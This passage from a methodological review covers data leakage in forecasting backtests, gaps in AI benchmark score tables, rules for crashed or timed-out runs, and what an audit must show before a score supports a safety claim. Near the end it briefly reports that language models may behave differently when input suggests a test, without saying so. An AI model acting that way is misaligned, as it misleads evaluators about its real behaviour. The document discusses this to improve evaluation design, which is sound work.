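TS-Arena avoids training overlap by accepting forecasts only before the outcomes exist. In each round, the platform provides the last 1,000 values of a series. Models have at most an hour, and for some series only about 15 minutes, to submit forecasts for the next one or three days. Submissions close before the next value appears. The platform also stores every version of each value, so researchers can later see which values were missing at the time and arrived afterwards.

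The platform's published ranking for 2025 has less protection because it comes from a backtest, and nobody registered the forecasts in advance. But each model entered the ranking only from its release date, so its training data couldn't have included the outcomes.

### A standard check that fails on clean questions

Language models used in backtests can also be trained on data from the test period. For example, a researcher might ask a model to estimate the probability, as of January 2025, that a certain law would pass by the summer. If the model's training cutoff (the date of the latest text in its training data) is December 2025, that data may include reports of the vote.

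Researchers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on those that resolved afterwards. They suspect leakage if the model does better on the earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested this check on questions whose outcomes the models could not have memorised.

Their questions came from the archive of ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts on open questions and scores them when the outcomes are known. They used 1,646 resolved yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, each with a crowd forecast from before the outcome. Their score is based on the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. If the model's forecast is p, the crowd's is c, and the outcome y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model's score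 is

(c − y)² − (p − y)²

A positive score means that the model was closer to the outcome than the crowd.

For each of five leading models, Zhang and Stadie kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff and split them into an earlier and a later half. Four models scored significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The usual check would have flagged all four for leakage.

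Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency. A model has more information about the months just after its cutoff than about a date a year later, and it can legitimately use it. The gaps also depended on the length of the period the questions covered. When the team tested all five models on the same short period, from March to July 2026, the gaps fell to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. If the documented cutoffs are right, memorised outcomes could not have contributed to the original gaps, but a change in question difficulty could have.

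### Why scores alone can't separate leakage from recent knowledge

Let m be a model's observed average error, m₀ the error it would have had without leakage, and L the amount by which leakage reduced the error. Then

m = m₀ − L

For events after the training cutoff, L is zero because the training data cannot describe events that had not yet happened, so the observed error equals the clean error, m₀. For events before the cutoff, only the difference m₀ − L is observable, and many pairs of values give the same difference.

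In an invented example, a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on questions before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions after it. All of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Clean error before the cutoff | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| The model knew more about the earlier period | 0.15 | 0 |
| Some recent knowledge and some leakage | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Only leakage | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Leakage, and earlier questions were harder | 0.25 | 0.10 |

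More questions would make the estimate of 0.15 more precise, but they wouldn't show which row is right. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, the leakage can be anything from zero to 1 − m, which is 0.85 here. The upper end is only a logical limit, since it would require a clean forecast that was always completely wrong.

Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage. The earlier questions may have been harder, and leakage may have raised the model's scores on them to the same level.

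### Two ways to measure the leakage

Zhang and Stadie show that one additional source of information is enough, and they describe two.

A known training cutoff can be used to estimate the effect of leakage. Legitimate information from training should become gradually less useful as questions move past the cutoff, while memorised outcomes stop there. A sudden increase in error at the cutoff is therefore a sign of leakage. If the average error is 0.16 just before the cutoff and 0.21 just after it, leakage lowered the error by an estimated 0.05.

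This method assumes that the error would have changed smoothly without leakage and that the documented cutoff is accurate. It measures leakage only near the cutoff. Estimating leakage for older questions requires extending the post-cutoff trend backwards and making a further assumption about its shape.

The jump at the cutoff can also be small even when leakage on older questions is substantial. News about events in the last weeks before the cutoff may not have reached the training data, and some events just after the cutoff were practically decided before it, such as an election with a clear favourite.

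The second method uses a comparison model that is free of leakage on all the questions, usually because its own cutoff is earlier. Suppose the audited model's error rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.21 after it, while the comparison model's error rises from 0.20 to 0.24 on the same questions. The estimated inflation is the difference between the two increases:

(0.21 − 0.15) − (0.24 − 0.20) = 0.02

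Adding this to the audited model's error before the cutoff gives an adjusted error of 0.17.

The method assumes that, without leakage, the two models' errors would change by the same amount, even if one model is more accurate. This is a demanding assumption because the comparison model's knowledge ends earlier and may fade at a different rate. If the comparison model is weak and makes little use of recent information, its errors change too little, and the estimated leakage is too large. A comparison model whose errors change too much can hide real leakage. Researchers can compare the two models' trends after both cutoffs, where neither has leakage, but they can't check the assumption directly on the earlier questions.

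Zhang and Stadie also tried asking each question in several wordings and checking whether the forecasts' errors followed a pattern typical of leakage. This method can detect partly memorised answers but misses fully memorised ones, and it doesn't measure how much leakage inflates scores. It also failed the team's stability check when applied to data from leading models.

### How partial memories inflate a score

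A model doesn't need to remember an outcome fully to gain from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves a forecast part of the way from its clean value, p₀, towards the outcome, y. If w is the share of the distance covered, the new forecast is

p = (1 − w)p₀ + wy

Subtracting y from both sides gives the remaining error:

p − y = (1 − w)(p₀ − y)

The Brier score is the square of this, so the leak multiplies the clean score, b₀ = (p₀ − y)², by (1 − w)². The inflation is the part that disappears:

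b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model without leakage would have given an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to 100% raises it to 70% and lowers the score to 0.09, a 75% reduction in error. A leak that moves the forecast only 30% of the way would still reduce the error by 51%.

The formula also implies that leakage matters most on questions with surprising outcomes. If the clean forecast had been 90%, the Brier score would have been 0.01, and even complete memorisation could have improved it by only 0.01. Two models that remember the same number of outcomes can therefore have their scores inflated by very different amounts.

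The factor w(2 − w) comes from squaring the error. If the score is instead the share of programming problems solved, the inflation is w(1 − s), where s is the model's success rate without leakage and w is the probability that it recalls a working solution. In that case, w = 0.5 gives half the inflation of w = 1. The formulas assume that leaked information never misleads the model.

### Tests with planted leakage

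To test their methods on known leakage, Zhang and Stadie planted it in training data. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text, mixed with invented news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One model's documents stated the outcomes, while the other's were identical except that the outcomes were removed, so it gained the same background knowledge without the answers. Each question's document appeared 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times, assigned at random.

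The difference between the two models' Brier scores was −0.003 for questions with no documents, which is consistent with zero. It was about 0.01 with one copy, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64.

At 64 copies, inflation rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The w(2 − w) rule predicted this pattern fairly well, with seven of ten predictions inside the measured intervals. It predicted too much inflation on the hardest questions because the leaked documents moved those forecasts less. These results support the rule as an approximation, but the test covered only one base model and a short additional training run.

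Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed an experiment called Hubble, in which researchers inserted test questions and answers into a language model's original training data. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 and 256 copies by 40. The results confirm that repetition matters, but these were ordinary knowledge questions without dates, so the experiment doesn't test whether a method can separate leakage from recency.

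The planted experiment also showed that the jump at the cutoff can detect a leak but overestimate its size. The jump was 0.052 in the model that had read the outcomes and 0.012 in the other. The true average inflation on the affected questions was 0.024, less than half the first model's jump.

Part of the excess was a side effect of the documents. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the model became more likely to answer "no" to every question. This lowered its scores only slightly before the cutoff, where most answers were "no", but it made the forecasts worse after the cutoff, where 36% were "yes". A jump can therefore combine better scores before the cutoff with worse ones after it, so subtracting the whole jump from a backtest score could overcorrect it.

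### Results on leading models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps at the documented cutoffs of released models. They measured each model relative to others to control for changes in question difficulty. For programming, they reported changes in the share of problems solved.

| Test | Model | Jump at its own cutoff | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, against other companies' models | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | No |
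| | Kimi K2.6 | 0.022 | No |
| | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | No |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.034 | No |
| Forecasts, against archived live forecasts from OpenAI models | GPT-5.4 | 0.037 | No |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.078 | Yes |
| Programming problems, against newer models | GPT-4o | 0.090 | Yes |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.095 | Yes |

The programming problems were a check on the method because other researchers had already documented leakage in them. Both models had a significant jump at their own cutoffs but not at any of the other dates tested.

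The result for GPT-5.5 suggests contamination but is uncertain. The comparison used forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes were known, so they couldn't contain leakage. But only 60 of the questions resolved before GPT-5.5's cutoff, and jumps of up to 0.048 also appeared at some dates without a cutoff. The jump was smaller in the comparison with other companies' models, possibly because their cutoffs were a month later than GPT-5.5's and they could have memorised the same outcomes. Zhang and Stadie describe the result as a sign of contamination at the cutoff, but don't allege intent.

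In a separate analysis with GPT-5 as the clean comparison model, none of five models had significant leakage after adjustment. For the main model in that analysis, a version of Qwen3.5, replacing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the leakage estimate to 0.055, which is expected under the method's assumptions. Qwen3.5's developer gives only the year of its cutoff, so the analysis could also miss leakage that affected all the questions equally.

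The backtests that showed no significant leakage may still contain some. The smallest effects the two analyses could reliably detect ranged from about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. Most of these tests would have missed the planted leak, which had an average inflation of 0.024 and a jump of 0.052.

### Web searches that return later pages

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. In a backtest, researchers usually restrict the search to pages dated before the question opened. If the date filter fails, the search can reveal the outcome even to a model whose training data ends before the test period.

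*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages per search engine. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (directly reveals the answer).

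| Result | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly suggests the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41% | 55% |

The model's ratings matched people's on 76% of the 134 pages that both rated, when the two lowest ratings are counted as one. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, so the exact percentages are less certain than the conclusion that the filters often fail.

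El Lahib and colleagues found four ways in which later information got through:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 had entries up to 2023.
- **Links to newer articles.** A 2016 article on North Korea carried a link describing a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page supposedly last updated in 2020 stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether a war would start by 2024.

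The last case is a form of informative missingness. A war's absence from the timeline is evidence only because the timeline covers years that a forecaster in 2021 could not have seen.

The team measured the effect on forecasts using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page revealing the answer. The average Brier score of gpt-oss-120b was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only pages that strongly suggested or revealed the answer.

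The improvement of 0.134 does not estimate the inflation in a typical backtest, because the team selected questions with a revealing page and gave the model about five leaking pages on average, without the many clean pages a real search would return. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

These findings affect how far a clean audit can be trusted. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a method for combining retrieved evidence into a forecast. They chose models with training cutoffs before the test dates and audited the pages their system collected. The audit compared each page's date with the question's cutoff and searched for wording that revealed the answer or appeared to have been written after the outcome. It found no violations.

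A date comparison would also have let through the page that mentioned Finland's NATO membership. The search for revealing wording might have caught it, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often their search finds known leaks. Any leakage would probably matter less for their main comparison, in which both forecasting methods received the same evidence, than for a claim about how accurately either method predicts the future. Only 157 of their 347 tasks tested forecasting, because the other 190 were adapted from ordinary research questions whose answers already existed.

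A safer approach is to save copies of web pages before the outcomes are known and let the system search only those copies. A present-day search engine may still rank the copies using what people have found relevant since the pages were saved, so the search index has to be frozen too.

### Live tests and their cost

The main drawback of a live test is the wait for results. The wait is short for TS-Arena, whose forecasts cover one to three days. But fev-bench includes yearly series with forecasts five years ahead, and a live version of those tasks would take five years, by which time the developers would probably have replaced the model.

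Live tests also cover fewer fields. TS-Arena started with 186 energy series because energy data arrive quickly, while fev-bench covers seven fields, including health and retail. Organisers of a live test must collect data and run reference models every day. A new model starts with no record, and good results over a few weeks may reflect unusual conditions rather than forecasting skill.

Live benchmarks also need a rule for forecasts that a model didn't submit. TS-Arena compares two models only on rounds that both entered, so it doesn't have to fill in missing scores. Filling them can change a ranking. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 and skips 40% of the questions at random, and the benchmark substitutes the crowd's forecasts, which average 0.10. The model's score becomes

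0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13

The model would then rank above a rival that answered every question and scored 0.14. If the benchmark instead filled in a 50% forecast for each skipped question, each would score 0.25, and the model's average would worsen to 0.19. The benchmark also needs a rule for missing outcomes, because if it fills them in, a model can score better by imitating the filled values.

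Some competitions hide the outcomes of a past period, which is quicker than waiting for new outcomes. But organisers have to limit the number of submissions, and Shchur and colleagues point out that developers can't examine which series their model got wrong. Hiding the outcomes also doesn't help if the model has already trained on the same events from another source.

Backtests are hard to replace in day-to-day development. A developer can use them to discard weak ideas, then register forecasts from the final model before claiming that it predicts the future well. As a compromise, TS-Arena publishes an archive of past rounds every quarter. A model may be tested on archived rounds only if all its training data predate the earliest round used. Developers get results immediately, but the rule relies on them to know and accurately report when their training data end.

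## Missing scores in tables of AI benchmark results

Much of the evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from tables with a row for each AI model and a column for each test. These tables are time-ordered data, and most of their cells are blank. Few people run old models on new tests, and developers often skip old tests when they release a new model, because leading models already score close to the maximum on them.

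In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 188 models on 316 tests up to May 2026 and found only 7.6% of the possible scores. They then merged near-duplicates and kept models with at least 15 scores and tests with at least eight. The smaller table, with 84 models and 133 tests, is still only 23.3% full.

A score's availability time is the day somebody published it, but a table sorted by model release date doesn't show that date. If a researcher runs a 2024 model on a new test in 2026, the score goes into that model's row, although nobody knew it until 2026.

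### How BenchPress estimates a missing score

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, BenchPress, works because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Two numbers per model accounted for more than 90% of the variation between models in the parts of the table with no missing scores, though these parts are small (for example, 42 models on four tests, or six models on 13). The first number reflects general capability, and the second separates kinds of task, with coding towards one end and competition mathematics towards the other.

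The method has four steps:

1. Convert each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores close to 0 or 100.
2. Rescale the scores on each test to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. Fit the formula below to the recorded scores.
4. Reverse the first two steps to turn the estimates back into percentages.

estimate = overall mean + model offset + test offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

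Here u₁ and u₂ are the model's two numbers, and v₁ and v₂ measure how strongly the test depends on each. The fit uses the whole table, so adding a model can change the estimates for all the others.

To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and from all the other models' scores. The median error was 4.6 points, which is fairly accurate, since running the same test with different software can change a score by more than five points. When two models' true scores on a test were at least five points apart, the completed table put them in the right order 92.1% of the time.

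They also used the language model GPT-5.5 to estimate the hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points when it was given the names of the models and tests, and 4.70 when it was not. The names may have let it recall published scores from its training data, so the lower error is weak evidence that it can estimate unknown scores.

### Why a hidden score differs from a missing one

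Standard theory for filling in such tables assumes that every cell is equally likely to have a score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that this assumption is false for benchmark results, because popular models and popular tests have far more scores than the rest. Newer models also tend to have scores on different tests from older ones.

Most of the scores come from developers' own publications. The research group Epoch AI acknowledges in the *FAQ* for its capability index that developers may report only results that make a model look good. If a developer leaves out a weak result, the missing score will tend to be lower than the estimate. A researcher can't detect this by hiding published scores and estimating them, because the weak result was never published.

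The 4.6-point error therefore applies to scores that somebody chose to publish. Estimates of scores that are actually missing are probably less accurate, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos found larger errors for models and tests with few recorded scores. They built a second model to predict which estimates are reliable, and the 20% of estimates it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.83 points, but this model was also trained on published scores.

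*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes MatrixFormer, a neural network trained on more than a million artificial tables. In some of these tables, the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself. The network fills in the missing values in a real table without further training.

Given 15 known scores, MatrixFormer explained more of the variation than an existing regression method on two of four collections of language-model results, including an earlier version of the BenchPress data, and less on the other two. These results use a different measure from the 4.6-point error, so they don't show which of the two methods is more accurate.

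MatrixFormer trained only on artificial tables, so it cannot have memorised real scores, as GPT-5.5 may have done. It can still use later information if a researcher gives it a table that includes later models.

### Estimating a score today and testing an old forecast

Whether an estimate of a missing score may use data from later models depends on the estimate's purpose. Suppose a 2024 model scored 40 on an old test and nobody ran it on a new one. Among the models known in 2024, scores on the new test were about half those on the old test, which gives an estimate of 20. After a researcher adds models from 2026, the best-fitting line becomes 0.8 times the old score minus 2, which gives 30.

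Someone estimating today how the 2024 model would do on the new test may use the 2026 models' scores. The resulting estimate of 30 rests on more evidence, but the later models could distort it if the relationship between the tests is curved.

A backtest has to use 20. Suppose a model from 2023 scored 10 on the new test, and a researcher checks whether a forecaster in 2024 could have predicted the best score in 2026 by extending a straight line. The best score in 2026 was 66.

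| | Models known in 2024 | Models up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the 2024 model | 20 | 30 |
| Gain from 2023 to 2024 | 10 | 20 |
| Forecast for 2026 | 40 | 70 |
| Error | 26 | 4 |

With the later models, the straight line appears to forecast very well. The leak comes through the two constants in the score conversion rule.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a test closer to a backtest. For each of 27 models, they fitted BenchPress only on models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

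This is a better test of how the method handles new models, but it selects the training data by model release date, so an earlier model's row can still contain scores published after the new model came out. For example, the table includes AIME 2026, a mathematics contest held after all 27 models were released. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that BenchPress predicts new models better when its training data include fairly recent models, so including later information could inflate backtest results.

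The errors are also too low because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 21 scores and they reveal ten, then ten of the 21 errors are zero, and the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors. Part of the fall from 4.83 to 2.57 therefore comes from counting these zeros. The zeros also lower the error in their headline result that five well-chosen tests recover the public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. They also chose those five tests using the same public scores.

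### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index places models that took different tests on a single scale. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it covers 264 models and 59 tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, in which a model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

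The fit uses only recorded scores. After dropping models with three or fewer scores, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 tests, about 19% of the table's cells. The fitted formula also gives an expected score for each blank cell. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, for instance, the WeirdML test has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08, so a model with an index value of 140 should score about 39%.

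Ignoring missing scores can still bias the index if developers withhold weak results, because the remaining scores make their models look more capable. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some tests itself and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad.

Epoch AI explains that it fits all the data together, so adding new models may slightly shift an older model's value even if nobody has run that model on anything new.

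In an invented example, a model scores 27% on a test with a slope of 0.1, which places its capability 10 points below the test's difficulty. If the fit estimates the difficulty at 160, the model's estimated capability is 150. Stronger models then take the test, and their scores lower the estimated difficulty to 155. The old model's estimated capability falls to 145, although its score hasn't changed. A real model has several scores, which makes the shift smaller. Ho and colleagues think that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet.

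When they added about 100 scores from before 2023 and refitted the model, the value for GPT-5 changed from 2.65 to 2.61 and the value for GPT-4 from 1.60 to 1.62. Leading models gain about 0.55 a year on this scale, so each change equals less than a month of progress. Adding later models could have a different effect.

A change of method can also revise the whole series. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch to a new statistical model on 4 November 2026. The current version includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A model with too few such scores at its release may qualify years later, after someone runs it on more tests. A backtest that uses today's list would include it from its release.

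### Backtests of AI progress

Ho and colleagues tested whether a straight line fitted to data up to the start of September 2024 would have predicted the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. They chose that date in hindsight as a hard test, because the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, appeared that month.

They describe ending the trend line in September 2024, but they don't mention refitting the capability values to the scores available by then. If they kept the values from the full fit, the points on the line already reflected results from 2025, which may have raised or lowered the forecast.

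Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a larger backtest, which fits eight types of curve to index values up to a cut date and compares their errors on later values, mainly over the next six months. The first cut is in June 2024, and each new cut adds one more observation. The index values come from Epoch AI's archive, and the report does not mention recalculating them at each cut, so a value for early 2024 could depend on scores from 2025 and 2026.

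One version of the data also leaks future scores through linear interpolation. It fills in the days between record-setting models so that a period with many releases doesn't look like faster progress. As a result, a curve fitted to data up to the midpoint between two records already includes half of the next rise.

Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of capability, including its index. The result held in versions of the data without interpolated days, so interpolation can't explain it. But the curve that did best on those three measures has separate trends for reasoning models and other models, and a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reasoning models to fit. The backtest is therefore better evidence about which curve describes the past than about which one a forecaster would have chosen.

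For a strict backtest, a researcher would do the following at each cut date:

1. Keep only the scores that were public by then.
2. Remove models that no longer have enough scores.
3. Refit the index and extend the trend.

She would also need a scale that a forecaster could have used at the time. The current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but GPT-5 did not exist in June 2024. Changing the scale alone multiplies every error by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which curve does best. But to compare a forecast from one fit with an outcome from another, she has to link the two fits through models that appear in both. Forecasting the score on a particular test avoids this problem, because refitting the index does not change a published score.

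The first step requires publication dates. Zeng and Papailiopoulos record the web address of the source for every score in their table, so an auditor could often find the date there.

### Runs that time out or crash

Some of the results behind a score can also be missing. Many tests now give an AI agent tasks that take minutes or hours, and some runs end without an answer. Suppose a model attempts 100 programming tasks. It solves 60, gives a wrong answer on 25 and runs out of time on 10, and a server fault interrupts the other 5.

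The researchers could rerun some of the 15 unfinished tasks. In this example, a second run would solve four of the ten that timed out and three of the five that the server fault interrupted.

| Rule for unfinished runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 15 as failures | 60/100 | 60.0% |
| Count timeouts as failures, rerun server faults | 63/100 | 63.0% |
| Rerun all 15 once | 67/100 | 67.0% |
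| Drop all 15 | 60/85 | 70.6% |

A rival model that finished every run and scored 65% would be ahead under the first two rules and behind under the last two.

How to score a missing result depends on why the run failed. If the time limit is part of the task, a timeout is a failure, because a user with the same limit would have received no answer. Dropping timeouts would also make the test easier, since harder tasks usually take longer. In statistical terms, these results are not missing at random.

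When a server fault unrelated to the model or the task interrupts some tasks, it is fair to rerun them, and dropping them should give a similar score. Here, dropping them would give 60/95, or 63.2%, if timeouts still counted as failures. A crash that the model itself caused, for example by using up all the memory, counts as a failure.

Rerunning tasks that timed out gives the model a second attempt that other models may not have had. If the model has a 40% chance of solving a task within the limit and always times out otherwise, one rerun raises its chance to 1 − 0.6², or 64%. That is a valid score for two attempts, but it isn't comparable with another model's score for one.

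Researchers need to set the rule before they see any scores, because otherwise they can choose the one that favours the model they prefer. In the example, that choice can change the score by up to 10.6 points. The written rule should state the time limit, the number of reruns, what evidence in the logs counts as a server fault and what happens if a rerun also fails. Whoever classifies the faults should not know which model produced the run. Publishing the number of runs with each outcome lets readers recalculate the score under a different rule.

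If a server fault destroys a model's entire run on a test, the model's cell in the results table should be blank. A zero would look like a real result, and the current version of the Epoch index would treat it as a score of 0.1% and lower its estimate of the model's capability. A blank would have no effect. If somebody reruns the test later, a backtest with a cut date before the rerun still has to treat the cell as blank.

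## What an audit must show before a score supports a claim about an AI system

Leakage matters most when somebody uses a score to decide whether a system is safe. Suppose a hospital will adopt an early-warning model only if it catches at least 85% of kidney failures a day ahead, at an agreed rate of false alarms. The developer tests the model on past records and reports a score of 0.88. The claim that the model meets the requirement depends on five premises:

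1. Every input was available at the prediction time.
2. The split between training and test data matches the way the hospital will use the model.
3. Any remaining inflation is smaller than a stated bound.
4. The audit could have detected an inflation large enough to matter.
5. The claim covers only the conditions of the test.

A score may still support a claim if some inputs arrived too late or the split was wrong, because the auditor can sometimes measure how much this inflated the score and include that amount in the bound. A claim that goes beyond the tested conditions is harder to fix. For example, a bound measured at one hospital may not hold at another whose laboratory takes two days longer to return results.

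### How much inflation the claim can survive

Let S be the reported score, B the upper bound on inflation and R the requirement. The audit supports the claim if

S − B ≥ R

The reported score of 0.88 is 0.03 above the requirement of 0.85, so the claim is supported if the audit shows that leakage inflated the score by at most 0.03. If the audit shows only that inflation is at most 0.05, the score without leakage could be as low as 0.83, and the claim is unsupported, although the model may still be good enough. With a bound of 0.02, the score without leakage is at least 0.86, and the claim is supported.

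Two audits can give the same estimate of how much leakage inflates a score but different upper bounds on that inflation. Suppose paired runs put the inflation at 0.01. The 95% interval might run from −0.03 to 0.05 in a small audit and from 0.00 to 0.02 in a large one. Narrowing the interval that much takes 16 times as many independent cases. A developer who reports only "estimated inflation 0.01" leaves out the upper bound, which readers need to judge whether the score supports the claim.

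The score has a sampling error of its own. With n independent kidney failures in the test, the 95% margin around 0.88 is about

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / n)

With 400 failures, the margin of sampling error is 0.032, so the score would not establish the requirement even without leakage. If leakage could inflate the score by up to 0.02, only 0.01 is left for sampling error, and reducing the margin to 0.01 requires about 4,100 failures. Subtracting both amounts is cautious, since both are unlikely to be at their worst together, but this is reasonable when patients depend on the result.

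### The evidence for each premise

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Inputs were available | Availability times for every version of every value, a change-the-future test, and the model's training cutoff |
| The split matches the use | A written statement of the use, and a count of the units and dates that appear on both sides |
| Inflation is bounded | Paired runs with an interval or, for a pretrained model, a leakage-adjusted score and the assumption behind it |
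| The audit could detect what matters | The smallest inflation the full procedure catches, measured with planted leaks |
| The claim stays within the test | A list of the places, dates, reporting delays and forecast distances tested |

When a model has trained on much of the web, nobody can fully establish that its inputs were available by the forecast date. Strictly requiring that proof would rule out almost every backtest of a language model. Zhang and Stadie argue that researchers can keep these backtests if a known training cutoff or a clean comparison model can serve as a reference. They reject using a copy of the model retrained only on text older than every test question, because it would be too outdated to stand in for the model under audit. A developer can therefore replace the proof with a bound on how much leakage inflates the score, but then has to defend the assumption behind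 that bound.

A split that doesn't match the intended use is sometimes harmless. In one of Hendel's experiments, letting the same students into the training and test data raised the AUC by only 0.002 on records of students' online clicks. The same kind of overlap raised it by 0.061 on mortgage records. A mismatched split alone may therefore not justify rejecting a score, but the developer can only find out whether the mismatch matters by running both splits. General-purpose models have no single intended use, so the developer has to name a use in the claim and choose the split for that use.

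The bound on inflation is the hardest premise to defend because it covers only the leaks that somebody thought to remove. An auditor who corrects the imputation and measures a difference of 0.01 still doesn't know how much the score was inflated by a diagnosis code that staff added after discharge. The best way to address this is to test the model on records collected after the developer froze it, since that test doesn't depend on a list of suspected leaks.

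Zhang and Stadie's estimates measure net leakage, so leaks that mislead a model on some questions can cancel leaks that help it on others. The net figure is the right one for the questions in the test, but it may not hold for a different mix.

The premise about detection is needed because a bound taken from a 95% interval accounts only for sampling error. Paired runs also miss any leak that both versions contain, however many patients the auditor adds. In the hospital example, the auditor should plant leaks worth 0.03 at several points in the pipeline and count how many the procedure finds.

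To meet the rule about tested conditions, the developer should name the changes that could matter and explain how the hospital would notice them. For example, slower laboratory reporting could make the model's inputs a day older without any change to the code. Applying the rule literally would forbid every claim about the future, because next year's patients were not in the test.

A language model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, and it may do so without mentioning that it has noticed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this problem. Even a score free of leakage therefore describes behaviour under test, which may differ from behaviour in use.

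### When a high score means danger

An inflated score makes the early-warning model look safer than it is. A score of 0.88 implies that the model misses 120 of every 1,000 kidney failures. If the score without leakage is 0.83, it misses 170, and staff who trust the model may be watching patients less closely than before.

Other tests measure abilities that could do harm. Suppose a regulator restricts any model that scores above 0.50 on finding security flaws in old versions of software. If the training data include later reports of those flaws, the model can recall them, and its score overstates its ability to find new ones. If a model scores 0.55 and leakage could have raised that score by up to 0.10, its score without leakage is between 0.45 and 0.55, so the audit can't establish whether the model exceeds the limit.

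If the same model had scored 0.45, inflation would not weaken the claim that it is below the limit, because removing a leak would only lower the score. The auditor should look for errors that make the score too low, such as counting runs cut short by a server fault as failures, or filling gaps differently in training and test data. The International Network also warns that evaluators can underestimate a model whose abilities do not appear under its default settings.

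### Whether overstating danger is harmless

One could argue that inflated scores on a test of dangerous abilities need no correction. Restricting a harmless model causes some delay and lost usefulness, whereas releasing a dangerous one could do far more harm.

For a single decision, this argument has force. Suppose wrongly releasing a model is k times as costly as wrongly restricting it, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Restricting it has the lower expected cost when

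p > 1 / (1 + k)

With k = 19, the regulator should restrict the model if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 5%. This policy could be right even if most restrictions turned out to be mistaken.

But this is an argument for a stricter limit, and the regulator can set one openly by lowering the limit from 0.50 to 0.40, which treats all models alike. Leakage raises scores by an unknown amount that differs between models, so the regulator may restrict a model that recalls old reports well and allow the release of one that is better at finding new flaws.

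A score that overstates a model's danger can also give false assurance when it becomes the baseline for later models. Suppose an old model scored 0.50, of which 0.10 came from recalled reports, and its successor also scores 0.50 when tested on fresh flaws. The reported scores are the same, although the underlying ability rose from 0.40 to 0.50. Anyone extending that flat trend would underestimate the next model.

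Leakage can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard and the score falls from 0.55 to 0.40. If 0.10 of the original score came from looking up published answers, and the safeguard happens to block the lookup, then only 0.05 of the 0.15 drop reflects a reduced ability to find new flaws.

A company might also cite the result on security flaws as evidence that the model can protect the company's software. Inflation seemed prudent when a high score meant danger, but here it overstates how well the company can defend itself.

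Overstating danger is often less harmful than understating it in a single decision about one model. It can still do harm, so an audit of a dangerous-capability test should estimate how much leakage inflated the score, especially if later models or safeguards will be compared with that score.

### What developers should disclose

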